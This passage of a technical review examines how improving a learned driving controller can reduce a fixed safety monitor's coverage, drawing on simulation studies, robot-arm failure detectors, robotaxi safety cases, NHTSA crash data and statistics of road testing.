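Terrosi and colleagues suggest that with training the controller learned to handle many of the situations in which it used to need the monitor, and that the remaining ones may be too hard for the monitor. This explanation fits the comparison between C2 and C5, but it fits the other controllers much less well. From C1 to C2 the controller crash rate almost halved, while coverage stayed at 0.76. The same happened with twice as many pedestrians, and with twice as many vehicles coverage even rose, from 0.71 to 0.75. After more training, C3 crashed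 more often than C2, and the monitor prevented a smaller share of its crashes.

Comparing every pair of controllers at each traffic level gives 40 comparisons. The controller with the lower crash rate had lower coverage in 24 of them, higher coverage in 12 and equal coverage in four. However, 16 of those 24 involve C5. Among the other four controllers, the better driver had higher coverage in 12 comparisons and lower coverage in eight. The results therefore show a large drop in coverage with one checkpoint, which happened to be the best driver, but do not support a general rule that monitors miss more failures when the controller is better.

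### A safer controller in a less safe car

The drop with C5 and a rise in the vehicle crash rate both appeared at every traffic level. Each cell in this table gives the C2 figure, then the C5 figure.

| Traffic | Controller crashes per km | Coverage | Vehicle crashes per km | Change in vehicle crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 → 0.29 | 0.76 → 0.57 | 0.120 → 0.125 | +4% |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 0.73 → 0.54 | 0.130 → 0.147 | +14% |
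| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 0.75 → 0.60 | 0.173 → 0.204 | +18% |
| Twice of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 0.74 → 0.60 | 0.192 → 0.220 | +14% |

The largest rise came with twice as many vehicles. Over 100 km, C2 on its own would crash 69 times. The monitor prevents about 52 of those crashes and misses 17. C5 on its own would crash only 51 times, but the monitor prevents about 31 of those crashes and misses 20. In terms of rates:

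$$0.69\times(1-0.75)=0.1725\qquad\qquad 0.51\times(1-0.60)=0.204$$

The controller's crash rate fell by a factor of 1.35, but the monitor's miss rate rose by a factor of 1.6, so the improvement in driving did not make up for the loss of coverage. Replacing C2 with C5 would have reduced the crash rate of the controller alone by 26 per cent but increased the crash rate of the car with its monitor by 18 per cent.

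The multiplication shortcut would have hidden this. A developer who had measured coverage with C2 and assumed that it still applied to C5 would have calculated a vehicle crash rate of 0.107 per km, averaged over the four traffic levels. The actual average was 0.174, so the estimate is 39 per cent too low. It also gets the direction of the change wrong. C2's average was 0.154, so the developer would have expected the car to crash about 31 per cent less often, when it actually crashed 13 per cent more often. (One table in the accepted manuscript labels the 0.154 as C1's figure, which Terrosi and colleagues corrected in the publisher's proof.)

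The 4 per cent rise at default traffic, from 0.120 to 0.125, is too small to mean anything. The paper gives crash rates and coverage to two decimal places, and rounding alone could produce a difference of that size. Rounding cannot explain the rises at the other three traffic levels.

The vehicle crash rates are also not an independent measurement. All 20 of them, for five controllers at four traffic levels, equal the rounded controller crash rate times the rounded miss rate to the last digit, so the authors evidently calculated them this way. Counting crashes in the replays should give nearly the same result, because each replay covers the same road as the original drive and stops at the same point. On a real road, a car drives on after an emergency stop and meets further hazards. The experiment did not measure how often it would crash then.

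### Why the monitor missed more crashes with C5

Coverage may have fallen with C5 largely because C5, like controller A in the worked example, no longer caused crashes that the monitor was good at preventing. But this cannot explain the whole drop, because C5 had more misses per kilometre than C2.

The figures show how much removal could explain at most. Suppose C5 had all of C2's crashes except some that the monitor would have prevented anyway. With twice as many vehicles, the number of misses would then have stayed at 17.25 per 100 km while the number of crashes fell to 51. Coverage would have been 1 − 17.25/51, or 0.66. The measured figure was 0.60. The same calculation for every traffic level gives:

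| Traffic | Coverage with C2 | Lowest coverage that removal alone could produce | Measured coverage with C5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Twice of both | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Removal could account for nearly the whole drop at default traffic and roughly two thirds of it at the other levels, where the rest must have another cause. These are upper limits, because C5 may equally have avoided some crashes that the monitor used to miss and had a larger number of new ones.

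C5 might have caused new kinds of crash, or it might have kept crashing in the same situations but in ways the monitor handled less well. In the authors' diagram of a decline in safety, the controller causes fewer hazards that the monitor could handle and adds some that it could not. They do not say which hazards these were. They could have used paired replay to sort the crashes by what the car hit and from which direction, but they published no such breakdown, so it is unclear what C5 did differently.

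The assigned traffic does not explain the drop, because C2 and C5 drove in the same traffic at each level. Denser traffic made the driving harder but did not consistently lower coverage. With twice as many vehicles and pedestrians as the default, C5's controller crash rate rose from 0.29 to 0.55, while its coverage went from 0.57 to 0.60. Doubling only the pedestrians lowered coverage by three to six percentage points for four of the five controllers, which might suggest that the monitor had trouble with pedestrians. The effect was weaker when there were twice as many vehicles. Doubling the pedestrians then lowered coverage by one to three points for three controllers, left it unchanged for C5 and raised it by two points for C1.

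However, the traffic levels are a crude measure of what a car encounters. They set the number of pedestrians and vehicles in the whole city, but two controllers on the same route can still meet very different situations.

### Longer drives into new situations

Every drive ended at the first crash, so a better controller usually got further along the same route. At default traffic, C1 drove 1.05 km per crash, C2 drove 2 km and C5 drove 3.4 km. C5 may therefore have encountered junctions and bends that C1 and C2 seldom reached before crashing. The frequency of each situation depended on the controller in this experiment, unlike in Popov and Strigini's model.

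An invented example shows how much this could matter. A route consists of two stretches of one kilometre each. The monitor prevents 90 per cent of the crashes on the first stretch and 40 per cent of those on the second. On every stretch that it enters, the weaker controller crashes with a probability of 90 per cent and the better one with a probability of 60 per cent. To keep the arithmetic simple, all crashes happen at the end of a stretch. Each controller starts the route 1,000 times:

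| | Weaker controller | Better controller |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes on the first stretch (missed) | 900 (90) | 600 (60) |
| Drives that reach the second stretch | 100 | 400 |
| Crashes on the second stretch (missed) | 90 (54) | 240 (144) |
| Distance driven | 1,100 km | 1,400 km |
| Controller crashes per km | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Coverage | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Vehicle crashes per km | 0.131 | 0.146 |

As in the comparison between C2 and C5, the controller crash rate and coverage fall while the vehicle crash rate rises. But the better controller is a third less likely to crash on either stretch, and the monitor works as well as before on both. Coverage falls and the vehicle crash rate rises only because the better controller spends more of its time on the second stretch, where the monitor is weak. If both cars had driven the same amount on each stretch, the better controller's car would have had a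 third fewer crashes, with or without the monitor.

The published figures make it unlikely, though not impossible, that the way the drives ended produced the whole effect. From C1 to C2, the distance per crash almost doubled at default traffic, but coverage did not change. Comparing C2 at default traffic with C5 at twice as many vehicles gives stronger evidence. Their controller crash rates were almost the same, 0.50 and 0.51 per km, so they got about equally far on the same 150 routes, yet coverage was 0.76 for C2 and 0.60 for C5. The heavier traffic does not explain this gap well, because C2's coverage was still 0.75 in that traffic. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from how C5 drove rather than how far it got.

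Such averages can still hide a difference. For example, C5 might have had many crashes near the start and a few very long drives. Distances for individual drives would help show whether there is a difference, as would tests that put every controller in the same situations.

The paper is also inconsistent about how the drives ended. One passage says that all drives continued until a crash, while two others say that they ended at a crash or at the destination. If many of C5's drives reached the destination, the length of the route limited how much farther C5 could get than C2.

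### How much could be due to chance

Terrosi and colleagues do not report the number of crashes or confidence intervals. Each controller made 600 drives at each traffic level and could crash only once per drive, so each coverage figure is based on at most 600 crashes.

The fall in coverage is probably too large to be a coincidence. With twice as many vehicles, about 80 crashes per controller would be enough to distinguish 75 per cent coverage from 60 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. There were almost certainly more than 80, because at C5's crash rate, 80 crashes correspond to 157 km of driving, or an average of only 260 metres per drive. Most drives would then have had to pass through 14 other places in the city and reach the destination within a few hundred metres.

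The rise in the vehicle crash rate is less certain, because it depends on the much smaller number of misses. If the two controllers have $m_2$ and $m_5$ misses, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio between their vehicle crash rates is about:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{m_2}+\frac{1}{m_5}}$$

The estimate would be most precise if all 600 drives with twice as many vehicles ended in a crash. In that case, C2 would have 150 misses and C5 would have 240, and the standard error would be 0.10. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 18 per cent rise would run from a 4 per cent fall to a 45 per cent rise, so even the largest of the four rises could be due to chance when taken alone.

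The four traffic levels together give stronger evidence. The same best-case calculation gives an average rise of 12 per cent, with a confidence interval from 2 to 24 per cent. It treats every drive as independent, but the four levels share the same 150 routes, so a few unusual routes could have shifted all four results in the same direction. On the other hand, C2 and C5 drove the same routes as each other, which may have cancelled out some of the random variation. A proper interval would require results for individual drives.

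### One training history and an immature car

All five controllers are checkpoints from the training of one network, so more drives would make the comparison between C2 and C5 more precise but wouldn't show whether another network would give the same result. Retraining from different random starting values might produce a fifth checkpoint with unchanged coverage or an even larger drop. Coverage barely differed between the first and last checkpoints in preliminary results that Terrosi and colleagues presented in 2021, which is another reason not to treat the size of the drop as typical.

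The cars were also extremely unsafe. Even with the monitor, C5 crashed about once every 8 km at default traffic. The authors stopped the training early because a mature car crashes too rarely for them to have counted enough crashes. A controller at this stage may still make gross errors, such as driving straight into an obstacle, which a monitor that watches the distance ahead is well suited to catch. A mature controller has probably lost most such errors already. Further training might then change coverage much less than it did here, or change it in a different way, and we can't tell from the experiment which is more likely.

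Crashes caused by the monitor are also missing, because a false alarm in the replay never made the car brake. Terrosi and colleagues left them out deliberately, to show that a problem can arise even if every intervention by the monitor is helpful. The monitor raised false alarms slightly less often with C5 than with C2 at every traffic level (with twice as many vehicles, for example, in 0.8 instead of 0.9 per cent of the safe time steps), so there is no obvious sign that including such crashes would have made C5 look worse. But the share of time steps with an alert is a poor measure of how often a car would brake hard in front of another.

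### What the authors claim

Terrosi and colleagues call their result a "proof of existence". They claim only that a safety argument cannot simply assume that a better controller will not make a monitor less effective. One training history and an unrealistically bad driver are enough to support this claim, because a single counterexample refutes the assumption. They do not claim that the effect is common or rare in real cars, and they warn against applying their numbers to any real situation. The evidence is stronger for the loss of coverage than for the rise in vehicle crashes, which could be partly due to chance or to the longer drives.

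They conclude that developers should test the controller and monitor together after every change to the controller. This takes far more work than testing them separately and removes the main practical advantage of a monitor that never changes. Developers could avoid this work if they had a convincing argument that coverage would not fall by more than a certain amount, but the experiment does not provide one.

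Terrosi and colleagues also ask what would happen if a developer used the monitor's alerts during training, so that the controller learned to avoid whatever triggers them. This should make the controller safer, but it might also reduce coverage further, because the controller would learn to avoid the hazards that the monitor can detect and get no such help with those it overlooks. They did not test this but propose it for future research, along with repeated training of more mature controllers to find out how often coverage falls.

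No follow-up or replication has turned up. City Research Online's July 2026 list of Lorenzo Strigini's publications, *Items where City Author is "Strigini, Lorenzo"*, contains no later experiment of this kind. His more recent papers deal with related questions, such as how far a safe record from before an update can support claims about the improved car. Francesco Terrosi's other papers, listed up to 2024 in the bibliography *Francesco Terrosi*, are about graphics processors and protection against hardware faults. Neither list would include a replication by another group.

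## Other experiments with monitors, controllers and harder situations

Terrosi and colleagues suggest that the situations in which a better controller still fails are the hardest ones for the monitor. This explanation combines two claims, that a monitor misses more failures in harder situations even if the controller stays the same, and that the same monitor performs differently with different controllers. Other experiments give the first claim some support, although harder situations sometimes led to more false alarms instead of more misses. They provide little evidence on the second, because the researchers who tested several controllers also changed the monitor. They also suggest that a monitor can miss failures because it learned from controller behaviour that has since changed.

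### Harder situations with the same controller

The bachelor's thesis *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees* (Cluitmans, 2025, Radboud University) simulated a car that has to avoid a parked one. The controller was the same simple lane-keeping program in all three scenarios. The monitor was a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions learned from examples. Its inputs were the steering angle, the distances from the car's two front corners to the parked car, and how fast those distances were shrinking. It predicted whether the cars would collide one second later, and an alarm made the car brake.

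In the first scenario, the cars always collided if they were in the same lane and never otherwise. The monitor had an extra input for whether they shared a lane, so it could predict collisions from that input alone. In the second, the moving car could drift into another lane, and the monitor did not have that input. In the third, the car pulled out of a parking space behind the parked car, which took much more steering.

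| Scenario | Runs with a crash, no monitor | Runs with a crash, monitor active | Share of crashes remaining | Runs with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same lane or not | 27.4% | 0% | 0% | 27.4% |
| Possible drift between lanes | 38.4% | 2.5% | 6.5% | 40.2% |
| Pulling out of a parking space | 35.5% | 5.4% | 15.2% | 74.1% |

Braking prevented the collision whenever the alarm came a full second ahead, so all the remaining crashes were detection failures. Pulling out was no harder for the controller, which crashed slightly less often than in the second scenario, but it was much harder for the monitor. The monitor raised more alarms and also had more misses, although more alarms should normally mean fewer misses. It raised an alarm in about 60 per cent of the runs that would have ended safely.

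This supports the first claim only in part. Cluitmans trained a separate monitor for each scenario, so the experiment shows that a good monitor is harder to build for a harder situation. It does not show how well a single trained monitor performs as situations get harder. Running the second scenario's monitor in the third would have tested that. The share of crashes remaining is also approximate. The simulation relies on random numbers, and a run in which the car brakes early uses fewer of them, so later runs may differ from the originals.

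A more direct test is to keep the same monitor and make the traffic heavier. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) trained a controller to drive a race car on a two-lane track with one other vehicle, then tested it with up to five. Their monitor predicted the distance to other vehicles over the next five time steps, subtracted a safety margin to allow for prediction error, and raised an alarm if the result was too small. One version used a margin fixed in advance from the prediction errors in normal drives. Another used adaptive conformal prediction, which adjusted the margin during the drive according to recent errors.

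The table below gives recall, with precision in brackets. Recall is the share of the car's minimum-distance violations that the monitor predicted, so the miss rate is one minus recall. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct. The last column and the rows for the small car come from two further tests, described below.

| Test | Fixed margin | Adaptive margin | Adaptive margin, monitor retrained |
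|---|---|---|---|
| Race car, one other vehicle | 0.96 (0.74) | 0.96 (0.75) | – |
| Race car, up to five others | 0.90 (0.67) | 0.97 (0.54) | 0.98 (0.59) |
| Small car, normal LiDAR | 0.66 (0.68) | 0.90 (0.56) | – |
| Small car, five LiDAR beams missing | 0.56 (0.85) | 0.56 (0.92) | 0.94 (0.76) |
| Small car, noisy LiDAR | 0.90 (0.79) | 0.96 (0.61) | 0.98 (0.79) |

With the fixed margin, the miss rate rose from 4 to 10 per cent in heavier traffic, but the results varied so much between trials that this could be chance. With the adaptive margin, the miss rate did not rise, but the share of alarms that were false rose from 25 to 46 per cent. A monitor that becomes more cautious can therefore keep its miss rate steady in harder situations, and an evaluation that counts only misses would not show that the situations had become harder. Denser traffic did not consistently lower coverage in the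 simulations of Terrosi and colleagues either.

### The same controller driving differently

The small car in the table is an F1Tenth, a one-tenth-scale racing car, which drove through a square of corridors in simulation. A neural network steered it using 21 LiDAR beams. Lin and colleagues removed some of the beams or added noise to the measurements, without changing the network. The monitor always received the exact positions of the car and the walls instead of LiDAR measurements, so the sensor faults could affect it only by changing how the car drove.

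With five beams missing, the adaptive monitor's miss rate rose from 10 to 44 per cent. The monitor's information about the walls' positions was as accurate as before, but the car now took paths absent from the monitor's training data, and the average error in the car's predicted position doubled. Noise made these predictions almost as inaccurate, yet the miss rate fell to 4 per cent. The adaptive margin probably explains the difference. With five beams missing, the errors in the predicted distance to the wall stayed close to their usual pattern, so there was little to make the margin widen. With noise it seems to have widened, which would also explain the many false alarms.

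Retraining a controller would also change how the car moves without changing the road, so this experiment is relevant to the second claim too. It shows that a change in driving alone can make a monitor miss far more failures, but it does not show that better driving has this effect. The car crashed less often with noisy LiDAR than with missing beams, and the miss rate was also lower with noisy LiDAR.

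The comparison with normal driving is less reliable than the comparison between the two faults. Lin and colleagues started the normal drives from many positions but started every drive with faulty LiDAR from the same position, so some of the rise from 10 to 44 per cent may come from the difference in starting positions. The monitor never braked the car, so these figures measure detection, not coverage.

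### Experiments with more than one controller

The most recent results that list several controllers separately come from robot arms. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) studied vision-language-action policies, which are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Its detector is a small additional network that uses the policy's internal signals to estimate, while the robot is working, how likely the task is to fail. The researchers tested two policies in simulation and two on a real robot.

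How often each policy failed in these tests follows from another figure in the paper, the F1 score of a rule that always predicts failure. F1 combines precision and recall. If a share $p$ of the runs fail, the rule has a precision of $p$ and a recall of 1, which gives:

$$F_1=\frac{2p}{1+p}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p=\frac{F_1}{2-F_1}$$

For the π0 policy in simulation, the rule's F1 was 0.527, which implies that about 36 per cent of the runs failed. The other failure shares in the table come from the same calculation. A higher detection score means that a detector is better at separating failed runs from successful ones.

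| Setting | Policy | Runs that failed | Detection score, existing method | Detection score, SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0 | 36% | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Simulation | OpenVLA | 71% | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Real robot | π0 | 58% | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Real robot | π0-FAST | 62% | 0.55 | 0.67 |

In both settings, the policy that failed less often had the lower detection score. This looks like the effect Terrosi and colleagues found, but the comparison is not fair because each policy had its own detector, trained on that policy's internal signals, so the monitor changed along with the controller. One network's signals may be more informative than another's, regardless of how well it performs. The difference in failures was also small on the real robot.

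The detection scores are hard to compare. Each is the area under a curve that plots detected failures against false alarms, and a detector that guesses at random normally scores 0.5. Here, the rule that always predicts failure scored zero, so the area apparently covers only the range of false-alarm rates that the nine tested thresholds produced. A low score could therefore mean that this range was narrow, not that the detector was bad at telling failures from successes.

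In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Continuous Improvement of Driving Automation*, Selva Kumar (2024) ran two complete driving systems, LAV and TFUSE, in the CARLA simulator. They ran as parallel channels of one automated car, partly so that the monitor could compare their outputs. The monitor looked for situations such as tailgating and inconsistent estimates of the car's position. Because the two systems ran together and the thesis lists its results by town, it does not test one monitor on two controllers. Selva Kumar concludes that developers need to adjust alarm thresholds to the characteristics of the driving system. If so, thresholds that suit one controller may not suit its successor.

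Older research uses steering networks in a simulator made by the online school Udacity. In *Confidence-driven Weighted Retraining for Predicting Safety-Critical Failures in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco and Tonella improved SelfOracle, a monitor that raises an alarm when the camera image looks unfamiliar. They trained three steering networks of the same design, one for each track, and tested whether the monitor could predict failures in rain three seconds ahead. One small version of the monitor predicted all failures on the lake track, 61 per cent on the mountain track and 36 per cent on the jungle track.

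These results are broken down by controller as well as by track, but they cannot be used to separate the controller's effect, because each track also had its own monitor, bends and scenery. None of the three controllers was obviously better than the others either, since all could complete several laps in sunshine without a failure.

None of these experiments ran one unchanged monitor with both a better and a worse controller, so the evidence that a monitor can miss more failures with a better controller still comes from the five checkpoints of Terrosi and colleagues.

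### Monitors that learn from one controller

Their monitor checks for physical danger, so if a new controller approaches a parked van in the same way as the old one, the monitor reacts in the same way. Many other monitors are trained on examples of how a particular controller behaves or fails, so they may react differently to the new controller even if it approaches the van in the same way.

In *D2MON*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues built a monitor from the crashes of one version of a driving system, Baidu's Apollo 3.5. They used a search program that varied the speeds and lane changes of the surrounding cars until Apollo rear-ended one. Ten hours of searching produced nine crashes, which the researchers sorted into two groups. They then changed the other cars' speeds by 10 per cent to generate about 500 more crashes for each group, and trained one neural network per group. During a drive,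 both networks assess the traffic four times a second, and either can trigger emergency braking.

In 500 simulated trials, crashes that were Apollo's fault fell from 313 to three. This is an impressive result for the system that supplied the training data, but all the training crashes are variations on nine originals from one version of Apollo. A later version might avoid both kinds of crash and fail in some other way that the training data doesn't include. Zhang and colleagues describe building the monitor as a one-time effort, which is realistic only if the driving software keeps failing in similar ways. They did not test the monitor on another version.

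A monitor that uses the controller's internal signals depends on the controller even more closely. Suppose a retrained network has exactly the same 100 crashes as the old one. A monitor based on stopping distance would prevent the same crashes as before. A detector trained on the old network's internal signals might now miss many of them, because retraining can change which signals precede a failure. In Popov and Strigini's model, the weights of the demands would be unchanged, but the monitor's coverage on each demand would have fallen. The cause would be the monitor's outdated training data, not harder hazards or a controller that no longer makes easily caught mistakes.

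*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* criticises monitors that use neuron activations, the internal signals of a network, because they do not account for the network being retrained. Its own monitor instead learns the conditions in which an object detector makes mistakes, such as particular combinations of weather, time of day and image contrast. The monitor does not need access to the detector's internal structure, but its rules still depend on which mistakes the detector makes. In the experiment, one rule marked certain overcast daytime images of city streets as unreliable. If retraining fixed the detector's errors on such images, the rule would cause only false alarms until the monitor was retrained too.

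SelfOracle depends on the controller less directly. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses each camera image to a few numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. The network trains only on images from normal driving, so it rebuilds unfamiliar images badly, and a large error triggers an alarm. This works if the controller fails mainly in unfamiliar scenes. Stocco and Tonella point out that the monitor can raise false alarms if the controller handles more new situations than the monitor does, and can miss failures if the autoencoder also learns to rebuild images of scenes that the controller cannot handle.

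A controller update could suddenly cause the first problem. Suppose a steering network used to fail in rain, but after an update it drives safely in it. A monitor trained only on sunny images will still raise an alarm whenever it rains, and almost all of these alarms will now be false. If the network's few remaining failures happen on sunny bends, the monitor will probably miss them because the images look normal.

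### Retraining the monitor

One remedy is to retrain the monitor as well. This takes fairly little effort for an autoencoder, because its training images need no labels. Stocco and Tonella's method collects images on which the monitor raises an alarm although the car is driving well, for instance staying close to the middle of the road. It treats these as likely false alarms and retrains the autoencoder, giving more weight to the images that the autoencoder reconstructed worst.

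In one of the best configurations, this reduced the average number of likely false alarms per track from 149 to three. The share of failures in rain that the monitor predicted rose from 73 to 91 per cent, and precision rose from 70 to 90 per cent. The monitor therefore raised fewer false alarms without missing more failures, whereas merely raising the alarm threshold would have led to more misses.

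Very small autoencoders benefited less. One that compressed each image to two numbers predicted 36 per cent of failures on the jungle track before retraining and 28 per cent afterwards. In one configuration, an older method that retrains on extra copies of the problem images increased false alarms on the mountain track from 91 to 114. The method also made the autoencoder worse at rebuilding images it had handled well before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The weighted method reduced this problem but did not remove it.

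The steering networks stayed the same throughout, so the experiment shows that retraining can correct gaps in what a monitor has learned about normal driving, but not how well the monitor would recover after a controller update. Treating an image as harmless because the car drove well on it is also risky. A car may get through light fog without trouble, and a monitor that has learned to accept fog may then raise no alarm when thicker fog makes the controller fail.

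Lin and colleagues tested a way to adapt a monitor to changed driving. Their method saves the parts of a drive that the monitor predicted badly, groups them, and trains an additional prediction network for each group. During later drives, the monitor selects the network that best fits the car's current movements. The method also keeps the original network, because a network retrained only on the difficult stretches became worse at predicting the rest of the course.

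With five LiDAR beams missing, this reduced the miss rate from 44 to 6 per cent. Only the monitor had changed, while the corridor, controller and sensor fault stayed the same. Most of the earlier misses were therefore due to a lack of suitable training data rather than to hazards that the monitor could not detect in principle. Alarms also came earlier, on average 4.8 time steps before the violation instead of 3.1, out of a possible five.

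The effect on false alarms was mixed. The share of alarms that were false fell from 39 to 21 per cent with noisy LiDAR and from 46 to 41 per cent with up to five other vehicles on the race track, but rose from 8 to 24 per cent with five beams missing. The monitor for missing beams had raised few false alarms before, but it had also missed almost half of the violations.

Developers can also try to prepare a monitor for changes in advance. SAFECAST adds distracting objects to the robot's surroundings, rewords its instructions and has the policy repeat the tasks. It uses these extra runs to train the detector and set its alarm threshold. The detection score rose for all four combinations of policy and setting, for example from 0.55 to 0.67 for π0-FAST on the real robot. For π0 on the real robot, the F1 score rose from 0.41 to 0.54, but always predicting failure would have scored 0.73. Rajaprakash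 and colleagues also kept the policies fixed, so their extra runs prepare a detector for new surroundings but not for a retrained policy.

The monitor in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* can keep learning when developers retrain the object detector. But the paper tests it with only one fixed detector, and the monitor's safety gain was zero for missed objects that could have led to a collision.

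Engineers only have to verify a simple, fixed monitor once, but after retraining a learned monitor, they have to check that it still catches what it caught before. Stocco and Tonella list this check among the challenges for monitors that adapt during use, but leave it to future work.

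## Evidence from road driving and human supervisors

Some robotaxis already carry an onboard check that resembles a safety monitor, and their developers keep updating the software it checks. If an update caused the check to catch a smaller share of failures, the developer might notice in its own logs, but outsiders almost certainly could not. Material from the robotaxi companies Waymo and Zoox and from the US road-safety regulator does not appear to include any monitor's miss rate by software version, though other developers may publish one.

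### Onboard checks in robotaxis

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a neural network that generates the car's trajectory and a separate onboard layer that verifies it. Similarly, Zoox's main software plans a trajectory, and an independent collision check, with its own perception and algorithms, determines whether the trajectory is safe or requires intervention (Zoox, 2026). Neither company appears to have published the share of dangerous trajectories that its check catches.

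Zoox says it uses a safety case, a structured and evidence-backed argument that the vehicle is safe enough, to decide whether to release an update. Before every safety-relevant change to software, hardware or operations, it estimates how many miles the fleet would drive per collision, per injury and per death, and compares these figures with those for human drivers on similar roads. The estimates draw partly on simulations that search for dangerous scenarios. Zoox weights each scenario by how often its fleet encounters it. It also replays recorded drives through the latest software.

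This procedure could avoid the multiplication shortcut. If the simulations run each new version together with the collision check, a loss of coverage will appear as extra simulated collisions. But an average weighted by frequency hardly changes if the check gets much worse at a very rare hazard. Zoox acknowledges this limitation and keeps a separate set of rare scenarios, many involving pedestrians or cyclists, in which the robotaxi must do at least as well as a human driver.

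Outsiders cannot repeat the calculation because, as The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026) points out, Zoox publishes neither its numerical target nor the figure its fleet currently reaches. Zoox says in Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) that three million miles of driving give it "quite a high confidence" in its predictions. Axios adds that the safety case reflects Zoox's own methods and assumptions and is not an independent certification.

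### Crash reports and recalls

In the United States, developers must report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a crash counts if the automated driving system was active at any time in the 30 seconds before it. Developers have five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, involves a pedestrian or cyclist, sets off an airbag or leaves a vehicle needing a tow. They must report less serious crashes monthly, generally if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000.

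These reports cannot be used to calculate a monitor's coverage, because they leave out the crashes that the monitor prevented. Suppose a company reports ten collisions with traffic from the side. Its monitor may have prevented 90 others or none, so the monitor's coverage of such hazards could be 90 per cent or zero.

Researchers cannot calculate even the vehicle crash rate of each software version from NHTSA's public crash data. According to the accompanying web page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, companies do not have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles drive. They can also ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the automated system, whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for, and the written description of the crash. In *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, Consumer Reports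 objects in particular to redacting the descriptions, because they help researchers understand how a crash happened.

Combining Zoox's collision count with its mileage does not give a reliable collision rate. The Next Web reports that NHTSA had logged 123 collisions of Zoox vehicles in autonomous mode by March 2026, and puts the company's total at about three million autonomous miles in August. That works out to about one collision every 24,000 miles, but the two figures are five months apart and cover many software versions, and the count includes collisions that other drivers may have caused.

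The public record is more useful for tracking which types of crash remain. The NHTSA files give the month, the type of road and what the car hit. After a company announces a major update, researchers can check whether collisions with stationary objects become rarer relative to collisions with crossing traffic. Such a shift could mean that the controller has stopped making the mistakes its monitor used to catch, but it could also have other causes, such as a move to busier streets. Comparisons across June 2025 need particular care because NHTSA introduced the damage threshold that month, which removed some minor crashes from the data.

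Recalls describe individual failures in more detail. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes how a stopped Zoox vehicle could, in rare cases, lose track of a person lying right next to it and drive off. A separate system detects impacts and alerts remote staff, which offers some protection if the vehicle hit the person, but someone who simply fell over would cause no impact for it to detect. The Next Web reports that in the summer of 2026 a Zoox robotaxi in Las Vegas did not recognise thick smoke and entered the scene of a fire, and the company recalled all 105 of its vehicles. A collision check might not react to smoke even when it works as intended.

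In both cases, a hazard remained after years of development. Neither case shows whether such hazards had become a larger share of the total, or how the collision check responded.

### Why road driving gives proof slowly

A developer could try to show that each updated car is safe simply by driving it. Suppose a car has the same probability $p$ of crashing in every kilometre, and that what happens in one kilometre does not affect the next. The probability of driving $n$ kilometres without a crash is then $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

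$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 300,000 kilometres without a crash, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the crash rate is one per 100,000 kilometres. If the true rate were higher than that, a crash-free run of this length would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. The 5 per cent figure measures how demanding the test was, not the probability that the true rate is above the bound.

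The same rule applies to deaths per mile and gives the 275 million miles that Jackson and colleagues cite. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013, and $3/(1.09\times10^{-8})$ is about 275 million. If a fleet had driven three million miles, roughly Zoox's total, without a death, the rule would give an upper bound of only one death per million miles, about 92 times the human rate.

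The assumptions are also hard to meet, because the car, the roads, the weather and the traffic all have to stay the same. After a major update, the miles driven with the old version no longer count directly, so $n$ goes back to zero.

Detecting a decline in safety takes even more driving. Suppose a car with its monitor crashes once every million kilometres, and an update raises that rate by 18 per cent, the largest rise in the simulations of Terrosi and colleagues. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the developer would need about 530 crashes with the old version. It would have to drive about 530 million kilometres with each version, and no developer would keep a car on the road through hundreds of crashes to complete the comparison.

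### Combining road driving with earlier evidence

Developers know something about a car before it reaches the road, for example from simulation or from verifying its monitor. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, developed a way to count this knowledge without exaggerating it. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible crash rate. Nobody can justify that much detail, and when crashes are very rare, the unjustified detail can determine the result. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a few beliefs that an assessor can defend. The result is the lowest confidence given by any prior distribution that fits those beliefs.

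In their main example, the developer aims for a car 100 times safer than human drivers. Call this target rate $\epsilon$, and let $\theta$ be the assessor's confidence, before any road driving, that the car meets it. The claim to prove is more modest, namely that the car's rate is no higher than the human rate $p$. After $n$ miles without a death, the lowest justifiable confidence in this claim is:

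$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

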